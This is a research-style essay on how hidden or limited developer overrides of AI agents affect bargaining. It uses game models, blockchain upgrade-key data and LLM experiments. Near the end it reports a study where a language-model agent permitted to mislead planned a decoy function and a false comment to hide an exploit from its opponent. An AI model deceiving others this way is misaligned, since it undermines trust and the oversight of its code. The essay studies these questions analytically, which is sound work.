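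This makes hiding hard to sustain in this model, because developers who follow their own interests push h past the point at which hiding works. While h is below 3/4, a developer loses nothing in negotiations by keeping a hidden override, and it has safety reasons to want one. As more developers do this, h rises. Above 3/4, keeping an override is better even for bargaining, because it yields 1 rather than 0.

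A firm without an override could offer evidence that falls short of proof. Suppose an auditor looks for overrides, including ones outside the code, and misses a share m of them but never reports one that isn't there. Birch will yield to a firm that passes if m is below 3(1 − h)/h. The auditor therefore has to catch just over a quarter of overrides when h is 0.8, about 84 percent when h is 0.95, and about 97 percent when h is 0.99. Imperfect audits can be useful when overrides are common, but they have to catch nearly all overrides when almost every agent has one.

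Whether a firm proves it has no override also depends on the cost of the audit. A firm without an override would pay up to 30,000 euros for a convincing audit when h is above 3/4, because passing would raise its payoff from 0 to 3. It would pay nothing when h is below 3/4. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* describes the general pattern, in which disclosure costs lead senders below some threshold to withhold their information.

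### When everyone already expects an override

For many agents, h is close to 1 because the companies that build the underlying models have said that people can correct them. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic instructs its Claude models not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. A counterparty dealing with an agent built on such a model has good reason to assume that someone can correct it, so Alder would gain little by concealing this.

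Birch cannot learn the scope of Alder's own override from the constitution, and unravelling is more likely here. Alder can show that its program rejects any message without a compliance officer's signature, which limits the part of the override that runs through the code.

Suppose a firm offers Birch the chip deal, and Birch thinks it equally likely that the firm overrides 20 percent, 90 percent or all of its releases. The average is 70 percent, slightly more than the two thirds Birch can tolerate, so Birch refuses to deal with a firm that stays silent. A firm that overrides 20 percent therefore gains by showing Birch its code. Birch can then infer that a silent firm is one of the other two types, which override 95 percent on average, and has even more reason to refuse. This works only if the other two types can't copy the 20 percent firm's code and keep a wider override in the warehouse.

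Developers may also stay silent about scope because they don't know who will read the disclosure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) links non-disclosure to uncertainty about what the audience prefers. In the cyberthreat example, an approval requirement reassured the other nation, but an override that lets an agent yield gave Birch a reason to hold firm on the testing line. A firm that publishes one description of its overrides for every counterparty will therefore do better in some deals and worse in others.

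### Showing an override only to programs that cannot exploit it

A developer could avoid this problem by choosing who sees the override. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, studied agents that reveal private information only to counterparts whose commitments meet a condition. Unravelling does not always make such conditions unnecessary. Their earlier, longer version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), gives examples in which being able to reveal information unconditionally is not enough.

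The main example adapts a model of war by Slantchev and Tarar. Country 1 proposes a division of a disputed territory, and country 2 can accept it or fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Both countries would benefit if a strong country 2 could let inspectors in and get a better offer.

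But country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would find it. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the right place and lose even more from one on the wrong place, so it will not launch a sneak attack while it has to guess. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead even though country 2 could have proved its strength.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a commitment device that reads the other's. If the other device is the agreed one, the first discloses its owner's information and plays its part in an efficient outcome. Otherwise, it discloses nothing and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem showing that this arrangement can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect while the others punished it and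 kept their own information secret.

Like copy-matching programs, the devices in the theorem recognise only the exact devices they expect. DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a version out of computer programs that can cooperate with differently written ones. The result is an approximate equilibrium, in which a player might gain slightly by switching.

An override can be like country 2's weak point. Suppose, for example, that Alder and Birch negotiate the chip deal and the testing line in the same week, and one inspection would cover both agents. Birch thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Alder has overrides and will use them whenever doing so benefits Alder. Birch also knows that any override on the testing line can only make the agent yield. Birch keeps its sensors in the chip deal because 70 percent is above the 2/3 limit, and yields on the testing line because 70 percent is below the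 3/4 threshold there.

In fact, Alder can block the chip release only for rare legal problems, but it has an override that would let it yield on the testing line. The inspection would reassure Birch about the chips but also show Birch that Alder could yield on the testing line. The table shows the combined payoffs from both deals, ignoring the rare legal problems.

| Alder's choice | Alder's total | Birch's total |
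|---|---|---|
| Show the code to nobody | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Show the code to anyone | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Show the code only to a program that will yield on the testing line whatever it learns | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

Birch would like to see the code without making any commitment, but Alder gains nothing by allowing that. If Alder insists on the condition, Birch does better to accept it and get 6 than to refuse and get 4.

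DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem relies on several assumptions:

- Players can keep information back, but they can't disclose anything false.
- Every player can prove exactly what its private information is.
- The players submit their devices simultaneously and independently, and the devices then decide what happens.
- All players start with the same probabilities for one another's private information.
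- They can all observe a trustworthy random signal, which lets them coordinate on outcomes that involve chance.

The second assumption would require a developer with no override to prove that it has none, which it cannot do. Conditional disclosure can therefore help a developer reveal the scope of an override it has, but not prove that it has no override.

The third assumption raises the same difficulty on Birch's side. Birch's program may be written to yield no matter what it learns, but Alder can't rely on that if someone at Birch can rewrite the program after seeing Alder's code. Alder would need to know that nobody at Birch has such an override. Birch's managers could also remember what they read and use it in next year's negotiations.

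Alder could reduce the second risk by letting Birch's program read the code inside an attested enclosure and report only whether the override was acceptable. Birch's managers would then learn that an acceptable override existed, but not which officer to call. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack the abilities their model requires, and they offer the model as an upper limit on what transparent agents could achieve.

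### An attacker that does not know about the human

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* contains a game in which a human's involvement is already hidden from an attacking agent. The attacker and a defending agent each choose between two moves, but the defender can also ask the human to choose for it. The attacker knows the payoffs, while the defender is unsure of them. The human also knows the payoffs, sees the attacker's move first, and picks the better reply for the defender with probability p. Unaware of the human, the attacker plans for a two-player game.

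The paper derives when the defender will ask. If the human always picks the better reply, some uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough reason for the defender to ask. If the human chooses at random, asking is never better than acting alone. If the human always picks the worse reply, the defender never asks.

The paper assumes the attacker does not know about the human and does not compare this case with an informed attacker, but the testing-line payoffs allow a comparison. Suppose Birch, the attacker, is unaware of the human helping Alder, the defender, and plays the equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, in which each firm holds firm half the time. If the human always replies correctly, Alder yields when Birch holds firm and holds firm when Birch yields. Alder then gets 1 or 4, respectively, and averages 2.5, compared with 2 without the human.

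If Birch knows about the human, it always holds firm, because it can count on the human to give way. Alder then gets only 1. Concealing the human is therefore worth 15,000 euros to Alder and costs Birch the same amount, since Birch averages 2.5 when it could have had 4. If the human is less reliable, the threshold is the same as for an unrestricted override, so an informed Birch holds firm whenever p is above 1/2.

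Knowing about the human helps Birch here because the human's best reply is to concede, which is not the case in many security settings. Suppose an intruder can attack one of two servers and gains 2 if it gets in but loses 1 if the defender blocks it. If it believes the defender guards one server at random, it expects to gain 0.5 and attacks. But if it knows that a human will see and block every attack, it expects to lose 1 and stays away. The defender then benefits from disclosure if even a blocked attack does some damage.

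### What a deceived counterparty loses

The harm from concealment depends on whether the hidden override affects a promise or a threat. In the chip deal, if Birch believes Alder has no override, it releases its sensors. If Alder then keeps the chips, Birch gets 0, compared with 3 if Alder had honoured the deal and 1 if Birch had known about the override and kept its sensors. On the testing line, a hidden override leads Birch to yield and get 3 when it could have held firm and got 4. Birch loses only the chance to exploit Alder, and the firms split evenly. Concealment is easier to defend in the second case, but a counterparty that discovers a hidden override may not know which purpose it served.

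A developer that says nothing about its control of the warehouse hasn't lied, but one that certifies that nobody can stop the release has. Grossman similarly distinguished laws against lying from laws that require disclosure. His result suggests that if honest sellers can prove their quality for free, laws against lying are enough, because buyers' scepticism forces sellers to disclose their quality. That reasoning doesn't carry over to overrides, because their absence is so hard to prove. The case for requiring developers to state what overrides they hold, with penalties for false statements, is therefore stronger than in Grossman's market.

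Grossman also considered products whose quality is too costly to describe or verify. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car was built, but can easily see whether it breaks down. A warranty against breakdowns can replace proof of quality, and buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty.

The contract that penalises a firm for keeping its batch could become such a warranty if Alder promised to pay Birch 30,000 euros whenever Birch releases the sensors and the chips do not arrive, for any reason. Birch would then get 3 either way. The promise would cost little for a firm with no override and a reliable warehouse, but a firm that planned to keep the chips would gain 10,000 euros and pay out 30,000. The analogy is imperfect because the chance of a breakdown in Grossman's model depends only on the product's quality, while Alder can choose to cause the failure.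 The warranty also needs a court or an escrow account to enforce it.

If neither is available, the main deterrent is the effect of discovery on later deals. According to *Precommitments*, an essay on how commitments support cooperation, the main penalty for breaking one's word is losing access to future cooperative deals. The essay uses the philosopher David Gauthier's word "translucent" for agents whose intentions others can judge better than by guessing, but not with certainty. A developer with a hidden override is translucent, since former employees, server logs or an interrupted delivery may reveal the override.

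Suppose Alder keeps the chips once, and there is a probability d that other firms find out and refuse to trade with it. Alder gains 1 now, but if they find out, it gets 1 instead of 3 in each later deal, a loss of 2. With n later deals, Alder gains from the deception on average only if 1 is greater than 2dn. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, honouring the deal is better once Alder expects more than five later deals. A firm that is about to leave the market lacks this reason to honour the deal, because it has no later deals to lose.

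A developer that hides an override to gain an advantage in bargaining may also have a reason not to use it in an emergency, since using it could reveal it. Suppose Alder expects ten more disputes over the testing line, and Birch currently yields because it thinks an override is unlikely. Then Alder's agent develops a fault during a dispute, and Alder can't correct it without Birch noticing. If Alder steps in, Birch will stop yielding in later disputes, and Alder will get 1 each time instead of 3, a total loss of 200,000 euros. If the fault would cost Alder less than that, Alder has a financial reason to leave it uncorrected, even if other people bear some of the damage.

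## Whether an override can be limited without losing its safety purpose

A limited override must let the developer stop a dangerous error without letting the developer renege on a deal for gain. The counterparty must also be unable to profit by forcing the developer to step in, as Birch did when it held firm on the testing line.

The best practical evidence comes from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. Anyone can read their code before depositing money, but their owners often keep a key that can pause or replace that code. The depositors, though mostly not AI agents, face the same problem as Birch.

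### How common pause and upgrade keys are

Estimates of the share of contracts that are upgradeable depend heavily on which contracts a study counts. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) classified 3 percent of 44 million contracts as upgradeable. Tesseract Academy's *USDC Has a Different Upgrade Key on Every Chain* (2026) took 6,316 contracts from lists of known protocols and tokens and found that 28.9 percent were upgradeable.

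The share is higher still among layer-2 networks, which process transactions outside Ethereum and record the results on it. Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues examined 129 such projects in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025). In about 86 percent of them, the operators could upgrade the code instantly, leaving users no time to withdraw. Large sums depend on administrators' keys. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), among the 500 contracts with the largest balances of ether, Ethereum's currency, those with such a key hold about 2.5 million ether.

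Tesseract Academy traced the upgrade power to its final holder in 656 contracts.

| Who or what holds the upgrade power | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A multisig, which needs a set number of signatures | 335 | 51.1% |
| A single private key | 132 | 20.1% |
| A timelock, which delays every change | 109 | 16.6% |
| Another contract of unknown type | 73 | 11.1% |
| Nobody, because the owner gave the power up | 7 | 1.1% |

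Eight of the multisigs, which control 140 of the 656 contracts, need only one signature. The census could not establish who controls the other 1,171 upgradeable contracts.

A careless reader of the code can also misidentify who is able to replace it. Many contracts have a function that returns the owner's address, but in 390 of the 656 it returned a different account from the one that can replace the code. These contracts sit behind a proxy, a fixed address that forwards calls to replaceable code. The proxy forwards calls to the ownership function too, so the address returned is the owner of the wrong contract.

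A counterparty that reads the code correctly can learn that a key controls an override, but not how many people must approve the key's use. On six blockchains, a single key can rewrite the code of USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. Its issuer, Circle, may require several people to approve each use of that key, but a rule requiring five approvals out of nine looks the same on the blockchain as one person acting alone.

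People use emergency powers in only a minority of the cases where they might help. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 thefts and failures from 2016 to 2026. They judged that an emergency power could have helped in 601 of them, and found that somebody had used such a power in 130.

### An override that can only stop the agent

The simplest limit is to allow a veto but no substitution or rewrite. Alder's head of purchasing could halt the agent but not order it to accept a different deal. This keeps most of the safety value, because the first step when an agent has gone wrong is usually to stop it.

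In the chip deal, though, a veto is all Alder needs to renege.

The remedy is to make a stop cancel both halves of the exchange. If either firm's veto returns both batches to their owners, Alder gets 1 by stopping the deal and 3 by letting it proceed, so it has no commercial reason to stop. Birch also gets 1 after a stop, so it gains nothing by provoking one. On the testing line, a stop that triggers the reduced schedule serves the same purpose.

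Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, similarly limits its emergency committee. Elem and Talmon report that the committee can stop the exchange from issuing reward tokens or pause a reserve that supports a token's price, but cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals, so users don't have to worry that it will trap their money. By contrast, Ishmaev and colleagues found that in about half of layer-2 projects, the operator that submits the network's results to Ethereum can freeze withdrawals, and so could hold users' money hostage even without the power to take it.

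A narrow veto can also fail to stop what it was meant to stop. After an attack on the trading protocol Balancer in November 2025, Sonic Labs froze the suspected attacker's accounts on its own network within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker signed permissions for an unfrozen account, which moved 78.5 percent of the money out.

Still, narrow powers don't seem to be less effective in general. In 52 cases with verified details, Elem and Talmon gave interventions aimed at single accounts or features an average containment score of 43.5 percent, compared with 40.4 percent for those that halted a whole protocol or network. The narrow ones were also slightly faster, with a median of 90 minutes versus 114. The attacks differed from case to case, so these figures can't isolate the effect of scope.

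### Escrow and very short commitments

Escrow holds the resources in a simple device outside the developer's control. Alder and Birch could each deposit documents of title with a small program that swaps them when both have arrived and returns them if either is missing at midnight. Once both are in, neither firm can renege, and Birch has no reason to pressure Alder's head of purchasing, who cannot change the program. Alder can still stop or rewrite its purchasing agent at any time.

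The weakness is that an error may come to light after the deposit, or may lie in the device itself. Balancer's developers gave some of their pools of deposited money a pause power that expired after a fixed period, so that users could eventually rely on nobody interfering. By the time of the November attack, the power had expired in the older pools, and the attackers drained them. In newer pools, where the power was still active, the team paused trading and contained the loss. Elem and Talmon recommend that a pause power expire only after the code has reached a security milestone, such as a formal proof of correctness or a long search that turned up no critical bugs.

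An escrow device also must have no upgrade keys, because if Alder can replace the device's code, the device is just another agent under Alder's control.

Alternatively, the agent can bind itself only for the moment of a purchase. It stays open to correction before and after, but nobody can interrupt it during the purchase. Blockchains suit this design because either every step of a transaction takes effect or none does. If the two documents of title change hands in one transaction, there is no moment when Birch has performed and Alder has not.

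Such a commitment is too short for a deal that takes days to carry out, unless the parties can reduce the deal to an instant transfer of ownership. It also allows one very expensive mistake. In a flash-loan attack, the attacker borrows a large sum, uses it to exploit a flaw and repays it, all within one transaction. Elem and Talmon call for the fastest available response to such attacks, but in their data the people holding emergency keys took a median of about 30 minutes to respond.

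Protection therefore has to come before the commitment. The developer can cap the value of any one transaction, or have software check it first. Elem and Talmon describe Phylax's Credible Layer, which lets a protocol declare states that should never occur. The network simulates each transaction and drops any that would lead to such a state. Linea, a layer-2 network, adopted the system in January 2026. The system works faster than any person could, but it catches only the errors that somebody has written a rule against.

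### Consent of everyone affected

The firms could agree that Alder may use its override only if Birch signs too. Alder then can't renege alone, but the firms can still correct a mistake that hurts them both, such as a wrong delivery address.

In an emergency, this lets Birch veto Alder's safety measures. Suppose a fault in Alder's agent will cost Alder 500,000 euros unless somebody stops the agent by evening. Birch can demand 400,000 euros for its signature, and Alder is better off paying. A hostile Birch could refuse to sign at any price, or cause the fault itself in order to charge for its signature. The design prevents reneging but fails the other two tests. It would do much less harm if it required Birch's signature for substitutions and rewrites but not for a stop.

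Control that is formally shared can also let one person act alone. Of the multisigs in Tesseract Academy's census, the one tied to the most valuable protocol has two signers, and either can act without the other. Voting power can be similarly concentrated. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examines organisations that run on smart contracts and make decisions by token holders' votes. In the 52 with suitable data, the largest delegate held a median of about 42 percent of the delegated votes. Where the required turnout was known, that delegate could meet it alone in about two thirds of cases. This doesn't show that anyone has abused the position, but a counterparty that reads "requires a vote" should check how many people must take part.

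### Private signals that deter renegotiation

Requiring consent to a change offers no protection when everyone who must consent would gain from it. Alder's earlier contract with a neutral third party had this weakness, because Alder and the third party could both profit from cancelling it once Birch had made a low offer. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) describes a contract that makes proposing such changes unprofitable.

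Their model has an employer and a worker whose effort the employer cannot see. In an example based on the model, the worker's satisfaction is the square root of the pay, minus 1 if the worker works hard. Hard work succeeds half the time, and idling never does. The contract pays 144 for success and 100 for failure, which costs the employer 122 on average if the worker works hard. Working hard and idling both give the worker a satisfaction of 10, so a tiny extra bonus for success would be enough to get the worker to work hard.

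Once the work is done but before the result is known, the employer can offer a flat 121. The worker is no worse off, because the pay no longer carries any risk, and the employer saves 1. But a worker who expects this offer will idle, collect the 121 and end up with a satisfaction of 11, so the chance to renegotiate removes the incentive to work.

Attar and colleagues add a step in which the worker can secretly report to the contract that the employer has proposed new terms. The report triggers a coin toss that only the worker sees. If the worker wins the toss, the old contract pays 196 for success and 144 for failure. If the worker loses, it pays 100 and 64. The worker then decides whether to accept the new terms.

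After a good toss, the worker rejects the flat 121 and the employer pays 170 on average. After a bad toss, the worker accepts, so the offer costs the employer 145.5 on average. The lowest flat wage the worker would accept after a bad toss is 81, and offering that would still cost 125.5 on average. Leaving the contract alone costs 122, so the employer makes no offer, and the worker has a reason to work.

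The report and the coin toss become public only if the original contract pays out, so that a court can check the payment. They stay secret if the two sides replace the contract. On a blockchain, the worker can record a scrambled message and reveal its meaning later. Since a smart contract can't easily send a private signal, Attar and colleagues also give a version with a public coin, in which the worker secretly chooses which face brings the better terms. They wrote a working program for this version and proved that a version of the mechanism survives unlimited rounds of renegotiation.

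The result assumes that any change needs both sides' consent, that the employer can't read the worker's report before making an offer, and that somebody enforces the final payments. An ordinary override violates the first assumption, because Alder's signed message needs nobody's agreement. The mechanism could work only if Alder first gave an outsider a say over rewrites. The second assumption rules out using Alder's own agent in the worker's role, since a corrigible agent shouldn't keep secrets from its developer.

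The mechanism also discourages useful changes. In the worked example, an employer that urgently needs new terms must offer a flat 169 to be sure the worker accepts, 47 more than the old contract costs. The mechanism should therefore protect the terms of a deal without affecting the developer's ability to stop the agent.

### Courts, councils and the law

Giving the override to a neutral body keeps either party from judging its own case. When attackers drained Balancer, they also took tokens issued by StakeWise, a protocol that pools users' deposits. StakeWise had given emergency powers to a group of seven signers, and its core team was only one of them. Elem and Talmon describe how the group destroyed the tokens in the attacker's wallet and issued replacements to an account the organisation controlled, which recovered $20.7 million. The team then started a vote to give up the power.

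A neutral body is usually slower than a single key holder. In Elem and Talmon's 52 cases, small groups of key holders typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes, delegated councils in 60 to 90 minutes, and organisations that needed a general vote in days or weeks. Councils still had a higher containment score than key holders, 54.4 percent against 38.0 percent, though only nine cases involved a council. The companion post, *Legitimate Overrides*, reports that the success rate of interventions rose from 10.9 percent in 2024 to 82.5 percent in 2025, so older comparisons may not reflect current practice.

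The body must also stay neutral. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn that a mediator who vouches for what agents are running could take bribes to misreport it, with little risk if no single agent can prove the lie. Similarly, Birch could bribe a council that has the power to stop Alder's agent to use it during a dispute. MakerDAO, which issues a digital dollar, had a module that could shut down its entire system in an emergency. Its successor, Sky, has since withdrawn the module. Elem and Talmon point to the danger of someone triggering it maliciously and the huge cost of unwinding the system.

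A legal system can limit an override without having access to it. A developer could build its agent to obey every order except unlawful ones. If a court ordered Alder to pay Birch, the agent would refuse to help hide Alder's money. This would make Alder's ordinary contracts more credible, because an AI that will break the law for its owner is useful for escaping court judgments.

The limit gives less protection against the original breach. In many legal systems, breaking a commercial promise isn't a crime but creates a duty to pay compensation, so a law-abiding agent might keep the chips and leave Alder to pay. The design also gives power to whoever writes the law, which is dangerous under a bad government. A developer might trick its agent into believing that it operates in another country, and the agent can also misread the law. It should therefore check whether orders to act are legal,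 but not refuse an order to stop because it thinks stopping would breach a contract.

### Notice and delay before a rewrite

A timelock requires the developer to publish any new program and wait, perhaps for a week, before it takes effect. If the chip deal takes two days, Alder can't escape it by rewriting the program. In a longer relationship, Birch can read the new program and leave before it takes effect. Ethereum's developer guide, *Upgrading smart contracts*, describes both this benefit and the drawback that developers can't patch a vulnerability quickly.

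At Bent Finance, an investment service, whoever held the single upgrade key installed new code that moved tokens worth $12 million to another account, then installed a clean version to hide what had happened. No one has confirmed whether an outsider stole the key or an insider used it. A week's public notice of the upgrade would have exposed the malicious code before it ran, but notice helps only if someone is watching and can cancel the change or withdraw in time.

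The delay must also cover every way of changing the code. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026), a study of bridges that carry assets between blockchains, found timelocks that a special role could bypass, and scores each such role as having no delay. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that users of the payment protocol UPCX had to wait 72 hours to withdraw their money, but administrators could act immediately. In April 2025, an attacker who had obtained an administrator's key took $70 million.

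Delay is most harmful when an agent is already doing damage. Elem and Talmon model the cost of an emergency as the time it takes to contain it multiplied by the damage per hour, plus the disruption from stepping in. They add a standing cost for the distrust that the power creates even when nobody uses it. Suppose Alder's faulty agent loses 10,000 euros an hour. A key holder who stops it in 30 minutes limits the loss to 5,000 euros, and a council that takes 75 minutes limits it to 12,500 euros. If a seven-day timelock delays the stop, the loss reaches 1.68 million euros.

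*Vault as a credit instrument* (2026), a study of pooled lending funds, suggests combining long delays with emergency powers that can only tighten risk limits. Alder could then lower its agent's spending cap at once but would have to wait a week to raise it. Alder could contain most faults immediately, but it could also cut the cap to zero just before the agent was due to pay Birch. The rule therefore doesn't prevent reneging unless Alder still owes the money.

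### Compensating the counterparty

The last design lets Alder use the override for any reason but makes it pay Birch each time. In the chip deal, if Birch releases its sensors and Alder stops its own release, Alder owes Birch a payment of c.

Alder gets 4 − c by overriding and 3 by honouring the deal, so any payment above T − R = 1 removes the gain from reneging. Birch gets c instead of 3, so only a payment of at least R − S = 3 fully compensates it. In this worked example, the right-hand column gives the damage that the release would have to cause Alder before Alder gained by overriding.

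| Payment to Birch (euros) | Alder's payoff if it overrides | Birch's payoff | Damage at which Alder overrides (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | None needed |
| 15,000 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 3 | 20,000 |
| 50,000 | −1 | 5 | 40,000 |

If Alder must pay Birch 15,000 euros after an override, Alder won't renege for profit, but Birch bears half of its own loss whenever Alder has a genuine emergency. If the payment is 50,000 euros, Birch does better from an override than from the deal, so it has a reason to trigger a false alarm. A payment of 30,000 euros, like the warranty described earlier, avoids both problems.

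That payment also gives Alder the right incentive to override for safety. The two firms together get 60,000 euros from a completed deal and 40,000 if Alder keeps the chips, so an override costs them 20,000 euros in total. If Alder has to pay 30,000 euros to override, it will do so exactly when the damage prevented would exceed that joint loss. Nobody has to judge whether the emergency was real, because Alder owes the payment either way.

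This result depends on Alder bearing all the damage. If three quarters of it would fall on other people, Alder won't step in until the total damage reaches 80,000 euros. Those people would then need further protection, such as a regulator that can order a stop or a rule that makes Alder liable for the harm. Insurance that covered the whole payment would cause the opposite problem, since Alder could renege and let the insurer pay.

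A fixed payment can become too high or too low if circumstances change. If Birch no longer needs the chips and could only resell them for 10,000 euros, it would prefer the 30,000-euro payment to the chips and might try to provoke an override. Alder could assure Birch of payment by putting the 30,000 euros in escrow beforehand, but it couldn't use that money in the meantime.

Compensation does not help against extortion. On the testing line, paying Birch whenever Alder orders its agent to yield would only add to Birch's reward for holding firm, so Alder should owe compensation only to a counterparty whose own program has cooperated.

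Alder could instead promise to pay a charity whenever it orders its agent to yield. If a clash leaves both firms with 0, a charge above 10,000 euros is enough to make Alder stand firm. But in the version where a clash costs each firm 970,000 euros, the charge would have to exceed 980,000 euros, which would make Alder let the accident happen. A small charge can remove the temptation to break a promise, but charges can make a threat credible only by making the developer unwilling to prevent the harm.

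### Keeping the power to stop without the power to escape

Delaying an override or requiring shared consent for it strengthens promises because the developer can't act as quickly or as independently. Both limits are most dangerous when an agent must stop immediately. The table compares the designs on the three tests.

| Design | Can the developer stop a dangerous error? | Does it prevent reneging? | Does it stop the counterparty from profiting by forcing its use? |
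|---|---|---|---|
| **Veto only** | Yes | Only if a stop cancels both sides' performance | Only if a stop gives the counterparty no more than the deal would |
| **Escrow** | Only before the deposit | Yes | Yes |
| **Very short commitment** | Yes, except during the transaction | Yes, for deals that fit in one transaction | Yes, during the transaction |
| **Consent of all parties** | No, if one party refuses | Yes | No, because a party can sell its consent |
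| **Neutral body** | Only if it acts fast enough | Yes, if it stays independent | Yes, if it refuses to order concessions |
| **Notice and delay** | No, if the damage is faster than the delay | Yes, for deals shorter than the delay | Yes, for disputes shorter than the delay |
| **Compensation** | Yes, at a price | Yes, above 10,000 euros in the chip deal | Not in disputes like the testing line |

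The conflict is greatest when one key controls everything. A developer can keep the power to stop an agent while giving up the power to escape its obligations. Alder's safety officer could halt the agent at any moment, without notice or anyone's consent, and Birch would then receive the 30,000 euros already in escrow. Alder could restart the same program whenever it liked, but would have to wait out the notice period before running a new one. If the firms disagreed about what was owed, an arbitrator could take time to decide, because the agent would already have been stopped.

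After a theft on the Sui blockchain in May 2025, a small group similarly used a fast power to stop transfers, and a much larger group used a slower one to move the money. Attackers had stolen about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange. The validators, who run the network, quickly froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from two of the attackers' accounts. A vote followed on whether to recover the frozen money. The Sui Foundation abstained, 90.9 percent of the stake supported recovery, and the funds went to an account that needed four of six signatures.

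The division works less well when stopping the agent causes the damage. If Alder's agent were running the cooling system in Birch's factory, halting the agent could cost Birch far more than any deposit. The agent would then need a safe fallback, such as handing the controls to Birch's staff, and Birch should inspect that fallback as carefully as the override. The deposit may also be too small to deter a developer with other motives, such as one willing to pay 30,000 euros to delay a rival's product by a month.

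The two nations in the cyberthreat example may have no neutral account to hold a deposit and no court to award it. They can still keep the power to stop their agents while limiting those agents to commitments so short or small that neither government would gain much by breaking one.

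## Whether real agents respond to disclosed code as the theory assumes

A well-limited override reassures Birch only if Birch's agent finds it in the code, understands it and acts on it. The exploitation argument depends on the same abilities, since Birch cannot press a developer about an override its agent has overlooked. Researchers have tested some of these steps with language models, hand-written programs and people.

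### How well language models read strategic code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers.

The programs came from a public library, so a model might recognise a famous strategy by its name. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore repeated the test on masked code, without comments or meaningful class names, and on obfuscated code, in which random strings replaced nearly all names. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the twelve models.

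| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning step by step | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B), answering at once | 68.5 | 66.4 | 49.8 |

The stronger models performed almost as well without the names, but Qwen Coder's accuracy fell to chance. Models also made more mistakes on programs that use randomness.

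Newer models can do much more with programs of this kind. Duclaux and colleagues used agents built on Anthropic's Claude models to write most of a 159,000-line body of machine-checked mathematics, which includes proofs of how pairs of programs play against each other. The ability to read short programs is therefore unlikely to remain the main obstacle.

The test still leaves out the most important thing about an override, which is what the program does when someone uses it. Alder's program would count as cooperative if no signed message arrived during the run, so a model could give the right answer without ever noticing the line that lets the head of purchasing keep the chips.

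How accurate Birch's reader must be depends on the game. Suppose, for example, that it is right 88 percent of the time, whether or not the feature it tests for is present, and that one agent in five has the feature. When the reader reports the feature, the chance that it is present is only 65 percent, because the four fifths of agents without it produce many false alarms.

In the chip deal, suppose the feature is an override too narrow to affect the deal, and every other firm would renege. Birch then has a 65 percent chance of getting the chips, well above the one third it needs, so it releases its sensors. On the testing line, suppose the feature is an override that Alder would use to yield. The chance that Alder yields is then 65 percent, below the three quarters Birch needs to hold firm, so Birch yields. The same imperfect reader is therefore accurate enough for cooperation here but not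 for exploitation.

### What language models write when they can read each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other. Kimi-K2 wrote the programs for both sides over ten stages, each a ten-round game. Before each new stage, it could study the opponent's previous program and the results so far. Each program also received its opponent's current code while it ran.

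Each agent had one of three goals. Some maximised their own score, some did so while avoiding deception and exploitation, and some had permission to mislead. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players on a grid gain a point for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose two points.

A second model, GPT-4o, classified the tactics. Agents allowed to mislead attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly. Agents told to avoid exploitation mostly wrote defences. They lost a moderate number of points to the other two types, and the agents allowed to mislead did not substantially outscore their opponents.

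One deceptive agent worked out that its opponent in the Coin Game always followed a simple greedy rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's reply to every possible move and choose the most profitable move. It also planned to include a decoy function and a comment describing the method as a slightly improved greedy rule. The finished program made the predictions but contained neither the decoy nor the comment, so a careful reader could have seen what it did.

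This is some evidence for the exploitation view, but the weakness was in the opposing program's own rule. Nobody could step in during a game, so agents had no chance to exploit a developer's willingness to yield.

The programs consulted their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they relied on the history of play. A counterparty that behaves this way may largely ignore a disclosed override until somebody uses it. It is also hard to tell whether readable code caused the cooperation, because tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation over repeated rounds without it. The chip deal happens only once, so Birch has no history of play to rely on.

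Copy-matching is brittle because it requires identical text. In a separate trial, two DeepSeek-V3 agents independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, even if the text differed. Over ten runs of twenty rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases. The instructions suggested this approach, so the trial shows that models can write such programs, but not whether they would without the suggestion.

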